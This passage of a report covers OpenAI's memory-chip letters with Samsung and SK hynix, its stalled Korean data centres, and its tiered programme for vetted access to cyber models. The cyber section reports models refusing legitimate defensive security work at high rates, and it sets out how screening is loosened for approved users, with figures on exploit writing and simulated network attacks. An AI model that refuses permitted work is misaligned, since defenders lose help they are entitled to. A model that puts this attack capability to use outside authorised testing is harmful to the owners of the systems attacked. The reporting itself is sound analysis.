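The price rises have made the October 2025 target much more expensive. At spring 2026 prices, 40 percent of the DRAM market costs about $62 billion a quarter, or nearly $250 billion a year. Two years of memory at that rate would use up the entire planned budget for Stargate, which is up to $500 billion over four years and also has to cover buildings and processors. When the companies signed their letters, IEEE ComSoc reported an estimate that the partnership would bring the Korean chipmakers more than 100 trillion won ($71.3 billion) over four years. At the later prices, $71.3 billion would pay for the full 900,000 wafers a month for about three and a half months. These figures are rough, since HBM and ordinary DRAM earn different revenue per wafer and a buyer of that size could bargain, but even a large discount would leave the cost of the full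 target well above the original estimate.

Samsung told investors in July 2026 that the memory shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would last through 2028, according to Chen (2026), in *Samsung*. Samsung had an interest in saying so, because it was asking customers to sign long contracts at the time. But memory stocks had stopped climbing that month because some investors feared that record spending on data centres would end in oversupply, according to Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*.

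Chipmakers have also changed how they sell memory. They used to negotiate prices every quarter, but Samsung now plans to commit 60% to 70% of its capacity to binding multi-year contracts. Customers who sign get a reserved volume at a fairly stable price. TrendForce's *South Korea Announces US$950 Billion AI Semiconductor Cooperation* (2026) explains that customers who don't sign may pay more and wait longer. OpenAI's letters of intent would not by themselves give it a reserved volume.

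### The agreements of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, at a summit in San Francisco with President Lee, the South Korean government announced chip partnerships worth $950 billion over five years. SK accounts for about $750 billion, including more than $500 billion with Nvidia, the largest maker of AI processors. The remaining $200 billion or so comes from Samsung's partnership with Broadcom, an American company that designs custom AI chips for large customers.

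The $950 billion includes preliminary agreements as well as orders, and not all of it is for memory. SK and Nvidia signed letters of intent, according to NVIDIA (2026), and their $500 billion total includes a data centre of up to two gigawatts that SK Telecom plans to build with Nvidia's processors. The companies have not said how much of that total is for memory. Samsung and Broadcom signed a memorandum of understanding that also covers making and packaging Broadcom's own chips, and they only "expect" it to exceed $200 billion through 2030, according to StorageNewsletter's *Samsung Electronics and Broadcom Expand Strategic Collaboration Across Memory and Foundry Technologies*. TrendForce warns that the sums depend on volumes, prices and whether new chips pass customers' tests. SK hynix's deal with Microsoft may be firmer, since Edaily calls it a mid- to long-term supply agreement for server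 memory.

Like OpenAI, Nvidia has letters of intent and no public commitment to a volume, but it was already a large and regular customer. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a visit to Seoul that the company was buying billions of dollars' worth of memory from SK hynix every year and that "that will only grow", according to Herald Business' *SK Group and Nvidia unveil 'AI partnership' Monday*. The two companies also develop new memory together, and had announced a multiyear partnership for this in June. HBM has to fit the processor it is used with, so a chipmaker that designs its next generation of memory around Nvidia's plans has good reason to reserve capacity for Nvidia.

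TrendForce's list of the July partnerships does not mention OpenAI, although up to $250 billion of SK's total belongs to companies other than Nvidia that TrendForce does not name. OpenAI could still benefit indirectly. It is developing its own AI processors with Broadcom, and some of the memory that Samsung supplies to Broadcom may end up in them. Computers with Nvidia processors also come with HBM already installed. In October 2025, SK Group said that SK hynix would support OpenAI's efforts to obtain processors, which suggests that both sides expected from the start that OpenAI could get memory this way. OpenAI would not need to place a large memory order of its own, but Nvidia and Broadcom would decide how much each of their customers gets.

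### Altman's visit in the autumn

The letters of intent had produced few public results by the following summer. ANI's *Sam Altman in South Korea* (2026), published before a trip Altman planned for June, still described Samsung's supply of advanced memory for Stargate as "potential" eight months after the signing.

Altman was in South Korea again on 31 October. He spent the morning with about 50 Samsung executives at a training centre in Yongin, south of Seoul, had lunch with Chey and managers from SK hynix and SK Telecom, and left that afternoon. Samsung described its session as a seminar on how AI will change management, and Altman talked about using AI well. The guest list suggests that the visit was also about chips. Jun Young-hyun, who runs Samsung's chip business, attended, and Altman brought Richard Ho, OpenAI's vice president of hardware, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman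 chats up Samsung*. Neither Samsung nor SK announced a new memory deal afterwards.

Jie (2026) wrote in the Korea Herald article *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* that Altman had arrived with two problems, finding enough memory and raising the billions needed to build the infrastructure. Both had become harder in the preceding days. Samsung had just told investors that it had sold all its HBM for 2027. SK hynix said that customers had effectively reserved its production through 2029 and were asking for more than twice what it could supply. TrendForce forecasts that the average price of HBM will rise by 121% in 2027, though part of the increase reflects a shift to newer, more expensive chips.

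OpenAI has few other memory suppliers to choose from. Samsung and SK hynix earn about 83% of the world's HBM revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM*. On a podcast two days before the trip, Altman had complained about a "very supply-constrained environment" and predicted that each memory maker would soon have about $100 billion a year in spare cash. He also called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's DRAM sits in personal computers, a remark that PC owners disliked. In September, OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its most expensive ChatGPT plan because demand for its Astra model exceeded its computing capacity.

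Jie notes that SK hynix's statement about 2029 counted volumes still under negotiation along with firm contracts, and OpenAI may be one of the customers the company was negotiating with. But Jie, writing thirteen months after the signing, also describes the 900,000 wafers as a production target, not a binding order.

### Did the letters secure demand for Korean plants?

In the autumn of 2025, many observers thought OpenAI's letters with Samsung and SK hynix were affecting the memory industry. TrendForce cited OpenAI's projected demand as one reason SK hynix's latest expansion appeared justified. A board can more easily approve a plant that will cost billions and open years later when one customer might want 40% of world output. The letters may also have affected companies that never signed one. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM* argues that the figure changed what manufacturers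 produced, whom they supplied and what they charged. It cites the American memory maker Micron's decision to leave the consumer market as a sign of how seriously the industry took the figure.

It is hard to tell how much of this OpenAI caused. SK hynix's new plant in Cheongju was due for completion by the end of 2025, and the first phase of its Yongin site was on track for May 2027. The press reported both dates the day after the signing, so the letters cannot have started these projects. The largest plans came later. TechInsights' *Behind the Headlines* (2026) reported that SK hynix published an investment strategy of 1,100 trillion won (about $714 billion) in late June 2026, three weeks after announcing its partnership with Nvidia. TechInsights attributes the expansion to demand for HBM from AI in general. Customers are asking for twice what SK hynix can make, so the plants would probably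 run at full capacity even without OpenAI.

The record since October 2025 therefore fits better with a weaker reading, in which OpenAI announced what it would like to buy and then had to compete for it with richer companies. Microsoft's capital spending, for example, was $45.2 billion in one recent quarter. At spring prices, 900,000 wafers a month would have cost even more than that. Microsoft also pays for its data centres out of an established business, while OpenAI has to raise much of the money from investors who, according to Jie, want clearer returns. The Deep Dive notes that OpenAI had already closed its video service Sora to control costs.

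OpenAI also benefits from not being obliged to buy 900,000 wafers a month at prices nobody foresaw in 2025. If the investors who fear a glut by 2028 are right, it could buy more cheaply then, while Samsung and SK hynix would bear most of the cost of idle production lines. Their binding contracts with other customers offer some protection, but TrendForce expects that buyers would try to renegotiate volumes and prices if spending on AI fell short.

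## The planned OpenAI data centres in South Korea

On the day it signed the letters of intent for memory chips, OpenAI agreed with SK, Samsung and the South Korean government to study building AI data centres in the country. A presidential aide named two 20-megawatt locations, and in February 2026 a minister told parliament that construction would begin the following month. By early December neither OpenAI nor its partners had announced that construction had started. By then, SK, Samsung and a third Korean group, GS, were building larger data centres of their own.

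### What the partners agreed

The memorandum with MSIT is the broadest and least specific of the agreements. It covers data centre sites, the use of AI in public services, and support for startups. *OpenAI to build 2 data centers in South Korea* (Son, 2025) describes it as nonbinding.

SK Telecom signed a separate MoU for one data centre in the south-west of the country. According to SK Group, the two companies would also develop data centre technology together and look for AI services to offer consumers and businesses.

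Three Samsung companies agreed to "assess opportunities" for more data centre capacity. Samsung SDS, the IT company, would design, build and operate the data centres, according to 매일경제's *OpenAI’s Stargate initiative on track with Korea’s Samsung, SK*. The other two are Samsung C&T, a construction company, and Samsung Heavy Industries, a shipbuilder. *OpenAI Partners With Samsung, SK Hynix on Stargate, Memory Chips, More* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the plans could include floating data centres, which would help explain the shipbuilder's role. Floating data centres need little land and can use seawater for cooling. OpenAI's own statement does not mention them.

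That statement also gives no town or capacity. Kim Yong-beom, President Lee's policy aide, provided these details, telling reporters that OpenAI would build one 20-megawatt data centre with Samsung in Pohang, on the east coast, and another with SK in South Jeolla Province, in the south-west. He also said the government had persuaded OpenAI to go to remote regions. Regional policy therefore influenced the locations, and OpenAI might have chosen differently if it had looked only for cheap power and a quick start.

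### What 20 megawatts can run

The industry measures data centres by electrical power because power limits how many processors they can run. OpenAI's economic blueprint mentions a site in the United States with about 400,000 AI processors on 1.2 gigawatts (1,200 megawatts):

1,200,000 kilowatts ÷ 400,000 processors = 3 kilowatts per processor

This includes a share of the power for cooling and other equipment. At the same rate, 20 megawatts would run about 6,700 processors, and the two Korean sites together would run about 13,300. The government's target of 50,000 is nearly four times as high. The conversion is rough because processors draw different amounts of power.

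By the end of April 2026, OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). The two Korean sites would add only 0.4% to that. Their location would matter more than their size, because some Korean customers want OpenAI's models to run inside the country. The 20 megawatts were only an initial capacity, so the partners may have expected to expand the sites later.

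### From a March start to "longer than expected"

In December 2025 the head of OpenAI's Korean office, Kim Kyunghoon, told reporters that the company was running two Stargate projects in the country. Its Stargate team had visited Samsung and SK in Seoul that week. Kim said that time was the most critical factor and that the partners were looking for ways to shorten construction, but they were still choosing a site.

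Two months later, on 11 February, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told a parliamentary hearing that OpenAI, Samsung SDS and SK Telecom were preparing to start construction in March. SK Telecom said the timing was still under review and Samsung SDS declined to comment, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Samsung SDS and SK Telecom set to start building data centres* (2026). An OpenAI official said the groundbreaking was still under discussion. An official in Bae's ministry said there was "no concrete administrative support yet" for the data centres and called the project "only at the first step", according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Accelerates Collaboration with Samsung and SK*.

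The March date was probably never realistic. A builder needs land, a permit and a grid connection before it can start, and OpenAI and its partners had not announced any of these. Such preparations can take months. Samsung SDS announced its investment in a data centre in the city of Gumi in January 2026, received the city's approval in late August and broke ground in November.

No groundbreaking took place in March, and in May Kwon called the talks productive. In July, Altman met President Lee in San Francisco and discussed AI infrastructure with SK's chairman. A meeting with Samsung was planned for the next day. Altman praised "the AI infrastructure projects South Korea is pursuing", but Han's account in *Sam Altman* (2026) does not name an OpenAI site.

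Kim Kyunghoon gave the first public explanation for the delay on 9 September, at a press conference for the first anniversary of OpenAI's Korean office. Kim said the technology was developing so fast that the data centre OpenAI had imagined in October 2025 was "a little different" from the one it now needed. Kim added that adjusting the plans was taking time and that there might be good news soon. In the interview published by 안, Kim still described the project as based on an MoU with each group. SK Hyper, one of the SK companies now involved, was newly created.

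The next day, ServerNews' *Firmus развернёт для OpenAI ИИ ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026) reported that the project had practically stopped because the companies could not find a site with enough power and water. SK said there had been no progress since the signing, and OpenAI said only that the project was under discussion. The explanation about power and water deserves some caution because it comes from unnamed sources in the Korean press, and ServerNews, a Russian site, took it from the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics. The article also places both data centres in the south-west, although Pohang is on the other side of the country. SK's remark is harder to dismiss, since SK is one of the two partners and had little reason to play down its own project.

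The project made no visible progress in the autumn. In October OpenAI's infrastructure chief, Sachin Katti, resigned after a year in the job, and the company hired a replacement from its rival xAI, according to *오픈AI 인프라 수장, 재직 1년 만에 사임…"AI 데이터센터 프로젝트 한창인데* (유, 2026). A new chief could easily want to review a small foreign project that has no site. Altman visited South Korea at the end of the month, replacing a trip planned for June, according to *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…AI·반도체 협력 강화* (박, 2026). After the trip, Jie still described the October 2025 agreements as preliminary.

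### Capacity from Firmus in Malaysia

On 8 September, the day before Kim Kyunghoon's press conference, the Australian company Firmus announced that OpenAI would use computing capacity at two Firmus data centres in Malaysia. The agreement provides dedicated capacity for multiple years, according to w.media's *Firmus signs OpenAI as anchor while contracted capacity passes 900 MW* (2026). OpenAI said the sites would help it meet growing demand in the region and worldwide.

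Neither the size of OpenAI's share nor the price is public. The figure of more than 900 megawatts in many headlines is the total that Firmus has under contract with all its customers, according to DealStreetAsia's *Nvidia-backed Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre capacity*.

OpenAI also could not use the capacity immediately. Only two of Firmus's seven sites, those in Australia and Singapore, were operating in September. The other five, including the Malaysian ones, were under development, and Firmus aimed to have them ready within 24 months. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, with investor meetings due to start the following week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI just anchored an Australian company’s Malaysian data centres*. By mid-October Firmus had postponed or shelved the sale, according to a Financial Times report cited in 정 (2026), *美 AI 데이터센터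 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. The Malaysian capacity could therefore be late as well.

In Malaysia, Firmus finds the land, raises the money and builds, and OpenAI rents the capacity. In South Korea, the government had said that OpenAI would set up joint ventures with the Korean companies, so it would probably have to invest in the buildings and agree with its partners on design, cost and ownership. Renting, as in Malaysia, is simpler for a company that needs capacity quickly.

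### What other companies are building

SK's largest AI data centre is in Ulsan. SK Telecom is building it with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, and broke ground in August 2025, before SK signed anything with OpenAI. The first 100 megawatts should start operating in the second half of 2027, and SK Telecom plans to expand the site to 1 gigawatt. In September 2026, SK's chairman, Chey, said the expansion had "almost come all the way to 900 megawatts" and that talks with large technology companies were moving fast (Lee, 2026, *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*). The expansion was still a plan, which Chey expected to announce soon.

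Samsung SDS broke ground in Gumi on 2 November, two days after Altman's meeting with Samsung executives. The data centre will start with 60 megawatts and can grow to 120, and Samsung SDS wants to finish it by the end of 2028. It will serve other Samsung companies, especially in training industrial robots, as well as outside customers, who can install their own processors there. *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi* (Nam, 2026) names no outside customer. Samsung SDS was to build OpenAI's data centre in nearby Pohang, in the same province, but has instead started this one, which has three times the capacity.

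GS has by far the largest plan, a 2.4-gigawatt campus at Donghae on the north-east coast. President Lee attended the groundbreaking on 28 November, and GS pointed to the region's abundant electricity generation, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export* (2026). GS has begun building only a 100-megawatt block, the one part with building and power permits, which should be ready in the first half of 2028. Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026) found no named customer, processor supplier or financial partner, and no explanation of how the power would reach the site.

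| Project | First stage | Full plan | Processors at 3 kW each | State in early December 2026 | Known customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and SK, South Jeolla | 20 MW | Not public | 6,700 | No exact site or start date announced | OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Samsung, Pohang | 20 MW | Not public | 6,700 | No exact site or start date announced | OpenAI |
| SK Telecom, Ulsan | 100 MW, second half of 2027 | 1 GW | 33,000, later 333,000 | Under construction since August 2025 | Amazon Web Services |
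| Samsung SDS, Gumi | 60 MW, end of 2028 | 120 MW | 20,000, later 40,000 | Under construction since November 2026 | Samsung companies |
| GS, Donghae | 100 MW, first half of 2028 | 2.4 GW, 2030 | 33,000, later 800,000 | Under construction since November 2026 | None named |

The processor numbers for Donghae are especially uncertain because GS has not said whether its capacity figures refer to power from the grid or power available to the computers.

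Pohang may also get an AI data centre without Stargate. A 40-megawatt project in an industrial park there had secured its power and all its permits by June 2026 and was due to open in October 2027, according to 메트로신문's *경북도, '포항 AI전용 데이터센터' 내년 10월 국내 최초 상업운전 개시* (2026). 남 (2026) reported in *국내 최초 상업용 AI 데이터센터 포항서 '첫 삽'…2028년 가동 예정* that by August the opening had moved to 2028 and construction was about to begin. It is unclear whether OpenAI is connected with the project.

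### Why the OpenAI project is late

Kim Kyunghoon did not say how OpenAI's needs had changed. One possibility is that newer processors required a different design. They sit closer together and produce more heat in a smaller space, so a building planned for an older generation may have the wrong cooling and wiring. Firmus is preparing its unfinished sites for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, which put 72 processors in a single rack. But builders can allow for such changes, as Samsung SDS is doing in Gumi by combining air and liquid cooling and leaving room for racks that need very different amounts of power. A new generation of chips would be a reason to redraw the plans, but it would hardly explain a year without choosing a site.

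Size is a more likely reason. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a 3.2-gigawatt data centre in the US state of Georgia, 80 times as large as the two Korean sites together. It is leading the design and construction itself instead of relying on the slow-moving Stargate venture, according to *오픈AI, 美 조지아에 44조원 AI 데이터센터 짓는다* (박, 2026). Four months earlier it had dropped a 600-megawatt expansion at its site in Abilene, Texas, in favour of other locations, according to *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (Argus Media, 2026). OpenAI may therefore see little reason to put its engineers' time into a 20-megawatt site.

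The shortage of power and water is a weak explanation for the original plan but a good one for a larger plan. The 40-megawatt project in Pohang obtained enough power for both of OpenAI's sites combined, and Gumi approved 60 megawatts. The rules may also become easier for small sites. According to Voltgrid News, MSIT published a draft on 20 November that would exempt data centres of up to 50 megawatts outside the Seoul area from grid impact assessments. The exemption would cover a 20-megawatt site but not one of several hundred megawatts.

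A large site would also have to compete for electricity. The government's investment plan of June 2026 includes 18.4 gigawatts of data centres, according to *South Korea AI investment* (Dina, 2026). It also includes a new chipmaking centre in the south-west, where SK and OpenAI want to build, and chip plants need a great deal of power and water. Experts quoted in *Labor, infrastructure remain hurdles for Korea's AI megaprojects* (Lee, 2026) warned that gaps in infrastructure could slow the chip plans. If they are right, a large data centre in the same region would face similar delays.

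OpenAI has had problems with power in the United States too. Skibell (2026) reports in *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* that the Georgia project ran into difficulties with the electricity supplier within a month of its announcement. 정 reported that a regulatory information company had counted at least 47 large American data centre projects that were delayed, were withdrawn or failed to win approval in 2026. Some Stargate sites were among those running late. South Korea is therefore not an unusually difficult place to build, and the delay there is partly an example of a wider problem.

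Cost is also a bigger obstacle for a large site than for the Korean project in its original form, which would be cheap by OpenAI's standards. Press estimates for Donghae put the infrastructure at about 30 trillion won for 2.4 gigawatts, and the total with processors and memory at up to 120 trillion won. At the same cost per megawatt, OpenAI's 40 megawatts would come to about 0.5 trillion won ($370 million) for infrastructure and 2 trillion won ($1.5 billion) in total, to be shared with Samsung and SK. By comparison, the first investment in Georgia alone is $20 billion. A 1-gigawatt site in South Korea would cost about 50 trillion won ($37 billion) at the same rate, and financing could easily delay it. In April 2026 OpenAI paused its Stargate project in Britain, blaming energy costs and regulation, while it was cutting back its spending plans before a possible stock market listing, according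 to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Korean partners may hesitate as well. In September Chey said it would be worrying to make huge investments without much return.

The form of the agreements meant OpenAI had little to lose by waiting, though it did not cause the delay. Samsung and SK were equally free to put their own projects first, and they had good reasons to, since Amazon was already a partner in Ulsan and the Samsung companies would use the Gumi data centre themselves.

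OpenAI seems to have outgrown the 20-megawatt plan and not yet found the power, money or terms for a bigger one. This explanation best fits the record, but it is an inference, since neither OpenAI nor its partners have published a revised capacity. It would explain why other companies' small projects have gone ahead while OpenAI's has not, and why Kim Kyunghoon and the unnamed sources gave such different reasons in the same week.

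OpenAI could still run its models in South Korea without building anything. Outside customers will be able to rent space at Gumi, and Donghae has 100 megawatts under construction with no announced tenant. Kim Kyunghoon said in September that OpenAI was talking to several Korean infrastructure companies about running its models in the country, and hoped they would one day be available through Korean cloud providers. Such an arrangement would closely resemble the one with Firmus and could serve Korean customers sooner than a joint venture that still has no site.

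## How OpenAI decides who may use its cyber models

Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme behind the Korea Cyber Action Plan, had been running for more than three months when Kwon spoke in Seoul. Applicants prove their identity and explain what security work they do. If OpenAI approves them, its models refuse fewer of their requests. By November 2026, researchers using the newest of these models had written working attacks on hundreds of previously unknown flaws in Linux, so approving the wrong applicant had become much more dangerous than it had been in February.

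### Why refusing every request fails defenders

A security team that learns of a vulnerability wants to know whether attackers could use it against the team's systems. The surest way to find out is to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and run it on a test copy of those systems. After installing the patch, the team runs the exploit again to check that it no longer works. An attacker needs the same code and may ask a model for it in the same words.

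AI companies first handled this problem by training their models to refuse and by blocking suspicious requests. They had reason to be cautious. In capture-the-flag contests, where players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text, the score of OpenAI's best model rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). But the models also refused defenders, many of whom still faced high refusal rates at all the leading AI companies the following summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Hospitals and banks can't switch to a less careful supplier as easily as criminals can.

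In April 2026 OpenAI began relying less on restricting its models and more on checking who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. It planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

A classifier, a separate program that screens requests for signs of abuse, can block a request to an OpenAI model, or the model itself may refuse because of its training. OpenAI can loosen the classifier for an approved account, but changing what the model refuses requires a differently trained model. The programme therefore offers both ordinary models with lighter screening and special "Cyber" models.

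### From application to removal

An organisation applies through a form that asks for its identity, a contact person, its existing relationship with OpenAI and the work it plans to do. The person who submits the form must then show government ID and provide basic business information, according to the OpenAI application page. OpenAI may also ask about the organisation's security skills and which account it will use.

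OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risks and the intended use. According to its help page, it also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity for others. This criterion favours a company whose software protects thousands of customers over a single school, even if both are equally trustworthy. A large contract with OpenAI does not guarantee access to the Cyber models.

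Members may use the programme only for defensive and authorised work, on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not share or resell their access, and they must tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect someone has stolen an account. If an outsider demands compensation because a member broke these rules, the member must pay, without the usual limits on its liability. Governments are exempt from this clause where the law forbids them to accept it. These terms shift much of the financial risk to members, which gives companies a strong reason to watch their staff.

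The government track, GTAC, has narrower terms. Members may use it only for an approved government task, for government systems or for infrastructure that a government has confirmed needs protection. Contractors may use it within the same limits. A company that wants to protect its ordinary office network has to apply for TAC instead. Government members may not use the models for offensive operations, which rules out much of the work of a military cyber unit or a spy agency.

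OpenAI has tightened its account rules. From 1 June 2026, individuals using the most permissive models needed a login that resists phishing, in which attackers use fake websites or messages to steal passwords. Organisations could instead declare that their own login system met this standard. From 1 September, every individual Daybreak account needed a hardware security key, a small device the user must have at hand to log in.

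Approval loosens the screening for tasks such as analysing malware, judging how serious a vulnerability is and checking that a patch works. The classifier still blocks requests to steal passwords, spread malware, hide inside a network or attack other people's systems. OpenAI also reviews activity afterwards and compares it with intelligence about known attackers and compromised accounts. If it finds abuse or the risk rises, it can block more requests, limit use, require a new login, move the member to a lower level or remove access. The contract lets OpenAI suspend a member "in its sole discretion" and without a refund.

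Monitoring creates a security risk for members. According to the help page, approval does not include zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI keeps no copy of a customer's requests and answers. Members who need it have to ask for it separately. Members' requests to the model may describe unpatched holes in their own systems, so a government agency has to trust OpenAI's security as well as its model.

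### The three levels of May 2026

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published three weeks before the announcement in Seoul, describes three levels of access.

| Level | What it permits | What it refuses or forbids | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (default) | Reviewing code, patching, general security advice | Writing exploits, even for published flaws | Everyone |
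| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Also malware analysis and exploits for a test system | Running an exploit against a live system | Most vetted defenders |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Also penetration testing and red teaming | Work on systems the user has no permission to test | A small group with stricter checks |

Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into a system, and red teaming is a broader simulation of a real attacker.

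OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests about a published flaw in common web software. The first was for a working demonstration. At the default level, the system either blocked the request or offered safer help, such as a tool that checks which version of the software is installed. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 built a deliberately vulnerable practice server, an exploit for it and instructions.

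The second request was to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and suggested ways to check the user's own systems without attacking them. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for the live test and ran it successfully on the practice server. The published request contains no evidence that the user was allowed to test the website. At this level of access, protection depends mostly on OpenAI choosing the right users and noticing if one misbehaves.

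OpenAI said it had trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests. It did not intend the model to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 or expect it to do better on every test, and it recommended that most defenders use ordinary GPT-5.5 with trusted access. A Korean agency that could use only the middle level in May would therefore have had fewer permissions, but its model would have been almost as capable.

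### Where allies enter the April 2026 plan

These levels put into practice the general cyber plan that OpenAI had published in April. The plan has five parts, which OpenAI calls pillars:

1. **Wider access for defenders.** OpenAI expands TAC to governments, large security companies and important industries, starting with finance. Smaller bodies such as hospitals and water utilities get help through security firms they already use.
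2. **Coordination.** Governments and AI companies share information about attackers and agree on which systems to protect first.
3. **Security at OpenAI.** The company protects its models from theft by outsiders and by its own employees.
4. **Control after release.** OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and can withdraw access.
5. **Help for ordinary users.** ChatGPT helps people recognise fraud and secure their accounts. Users were already sending it more than 15 million messages a month to ask whether something was a scam.

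OpenAI's promise to allies takes up two sentences under the plan's first pillar. The company set no date, named no country, and did not explain how it would decide which allies to trust. The specific parts of the plan are about the United States, such as its mentions of federal agencies and of programmes supported by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Under the second pillar, OpenAI proposed a centre where governments and companies would exchange warnings in real time, but it did not promise allies a place there.

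### From GPT-5.5-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI has replaced its cyber models quickly. In June it released a full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it presented as a way to help defenders patch flaws (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*). This version was both more permissive and more capable than GPT-5.5. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test based on known flaws in real software, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The improvement was larger on ExploitGym, which measures how often a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, the skill attackers want most. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on that test, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*.

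On 10 August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models without the usual external screening. Daybreak Red adds the Cyber models for people who write exploits or simulate attacks for work. Blue is close to the old middle level and Red to the old top level.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much the tiers differ. The company tested how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, complied with 1.5% of them under its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. Removing the external screening made almost no difference because the model had been trained to decline such requests. GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber with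 95.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber had therefore been refusing about two in five requests of this kind, even from fully vetted researchers.

GPT-5.6-Cyber had mixed results on tests of skill rather than compliance. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym and was better at finding new flaws and judging their severity. But it did worse than Sol on a test that also graded report quality, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. It also did worse on a harder exploit test under the standard step limit. Blue may work just as well for a team that mostly needs to find flaws and explain them to a software maker.

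GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework, according to OpenAI's (2026) system card on the model's risks and safeguards. The public can use Astra to review and patch code, but at launch it would not write exploits, even as demonstrations. OpenAI planned to relax some of these limits for Daybreak members, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

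OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth cyber model of the year, on 5 November. It rates this model Critical too and gave it first to a small group of Red customers; the rest were due to get access within weeks. OpenAI also opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers, according to Riley (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*. More organisations and individual researchers could test Astra for defensive work through Blue.

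OpenAI also reaches defenders through other companies. It announced partnerships with 16 large security vendors in August, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. Among the partners in OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, Check Point uses the models to work out which flaws attackers could exploit, and Cisco is testing both tiers in a scanner that looks for hidden threats in the add-ons of AI agents. Unlike ordinary TAC members, these partners may build the models into products for their customers, with help from OpenAI's engineers on safeguards. A hospital can then benefit without applying for access or hiring anyone who knows how to use a cyber model, but it depends on the vendor's controls as well as OpenAI's.

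Cost is another barrier, because searching a large codebase takes a lot of computing power. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services in the United States and abroad, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 on 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, including analysing programs without their source code and breaking into websites. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 52.4% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

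The institute also uses cyber ranges, which are practice networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and the other simulates an industrial control system. Mythos was the first model to complete the company attack, and GPT-5.5 came close to matching it, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

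| Model | Company network | Industrial system |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first test | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first test | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later test | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | No published figure |

The last row comes from OpenAI, and the later results for Mythos and GPT-5.5 come from AISI. With ten attempts each, a difference of one success could easily be chance, so the first test could not show which model was better. The rise from 2 successes for GPT-5.5 to 7 for GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to attribute to chance, though two equally good models would produce a gap that wide about one time in 14.

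The ranges are easier than most real targets because they are small, nobody defends them, and the model starts with access to the network. A real company has monitoring software and staff who may notice an intruder before the attack is finished. The results show that these models can plan and carry out a long attack, but not how often such an attack would succeed against a well-run bank.

AISI regards such abilities as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a company can't keep dangerous cyber skills out of its public models by training them only into special ones. Tests of GPT-6 Cyber fit this view. OpenAI said it beats Astra on most cyber tasks, but Irregular, a security firm that tested both, found them about equally good except on long, multi-step tasks, where GPT-6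 Cyber was stronger. Neither got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests. The main advantage vetted users have over the public is therefore permission to use these abilities.

### Whether trusted access leads to more patches

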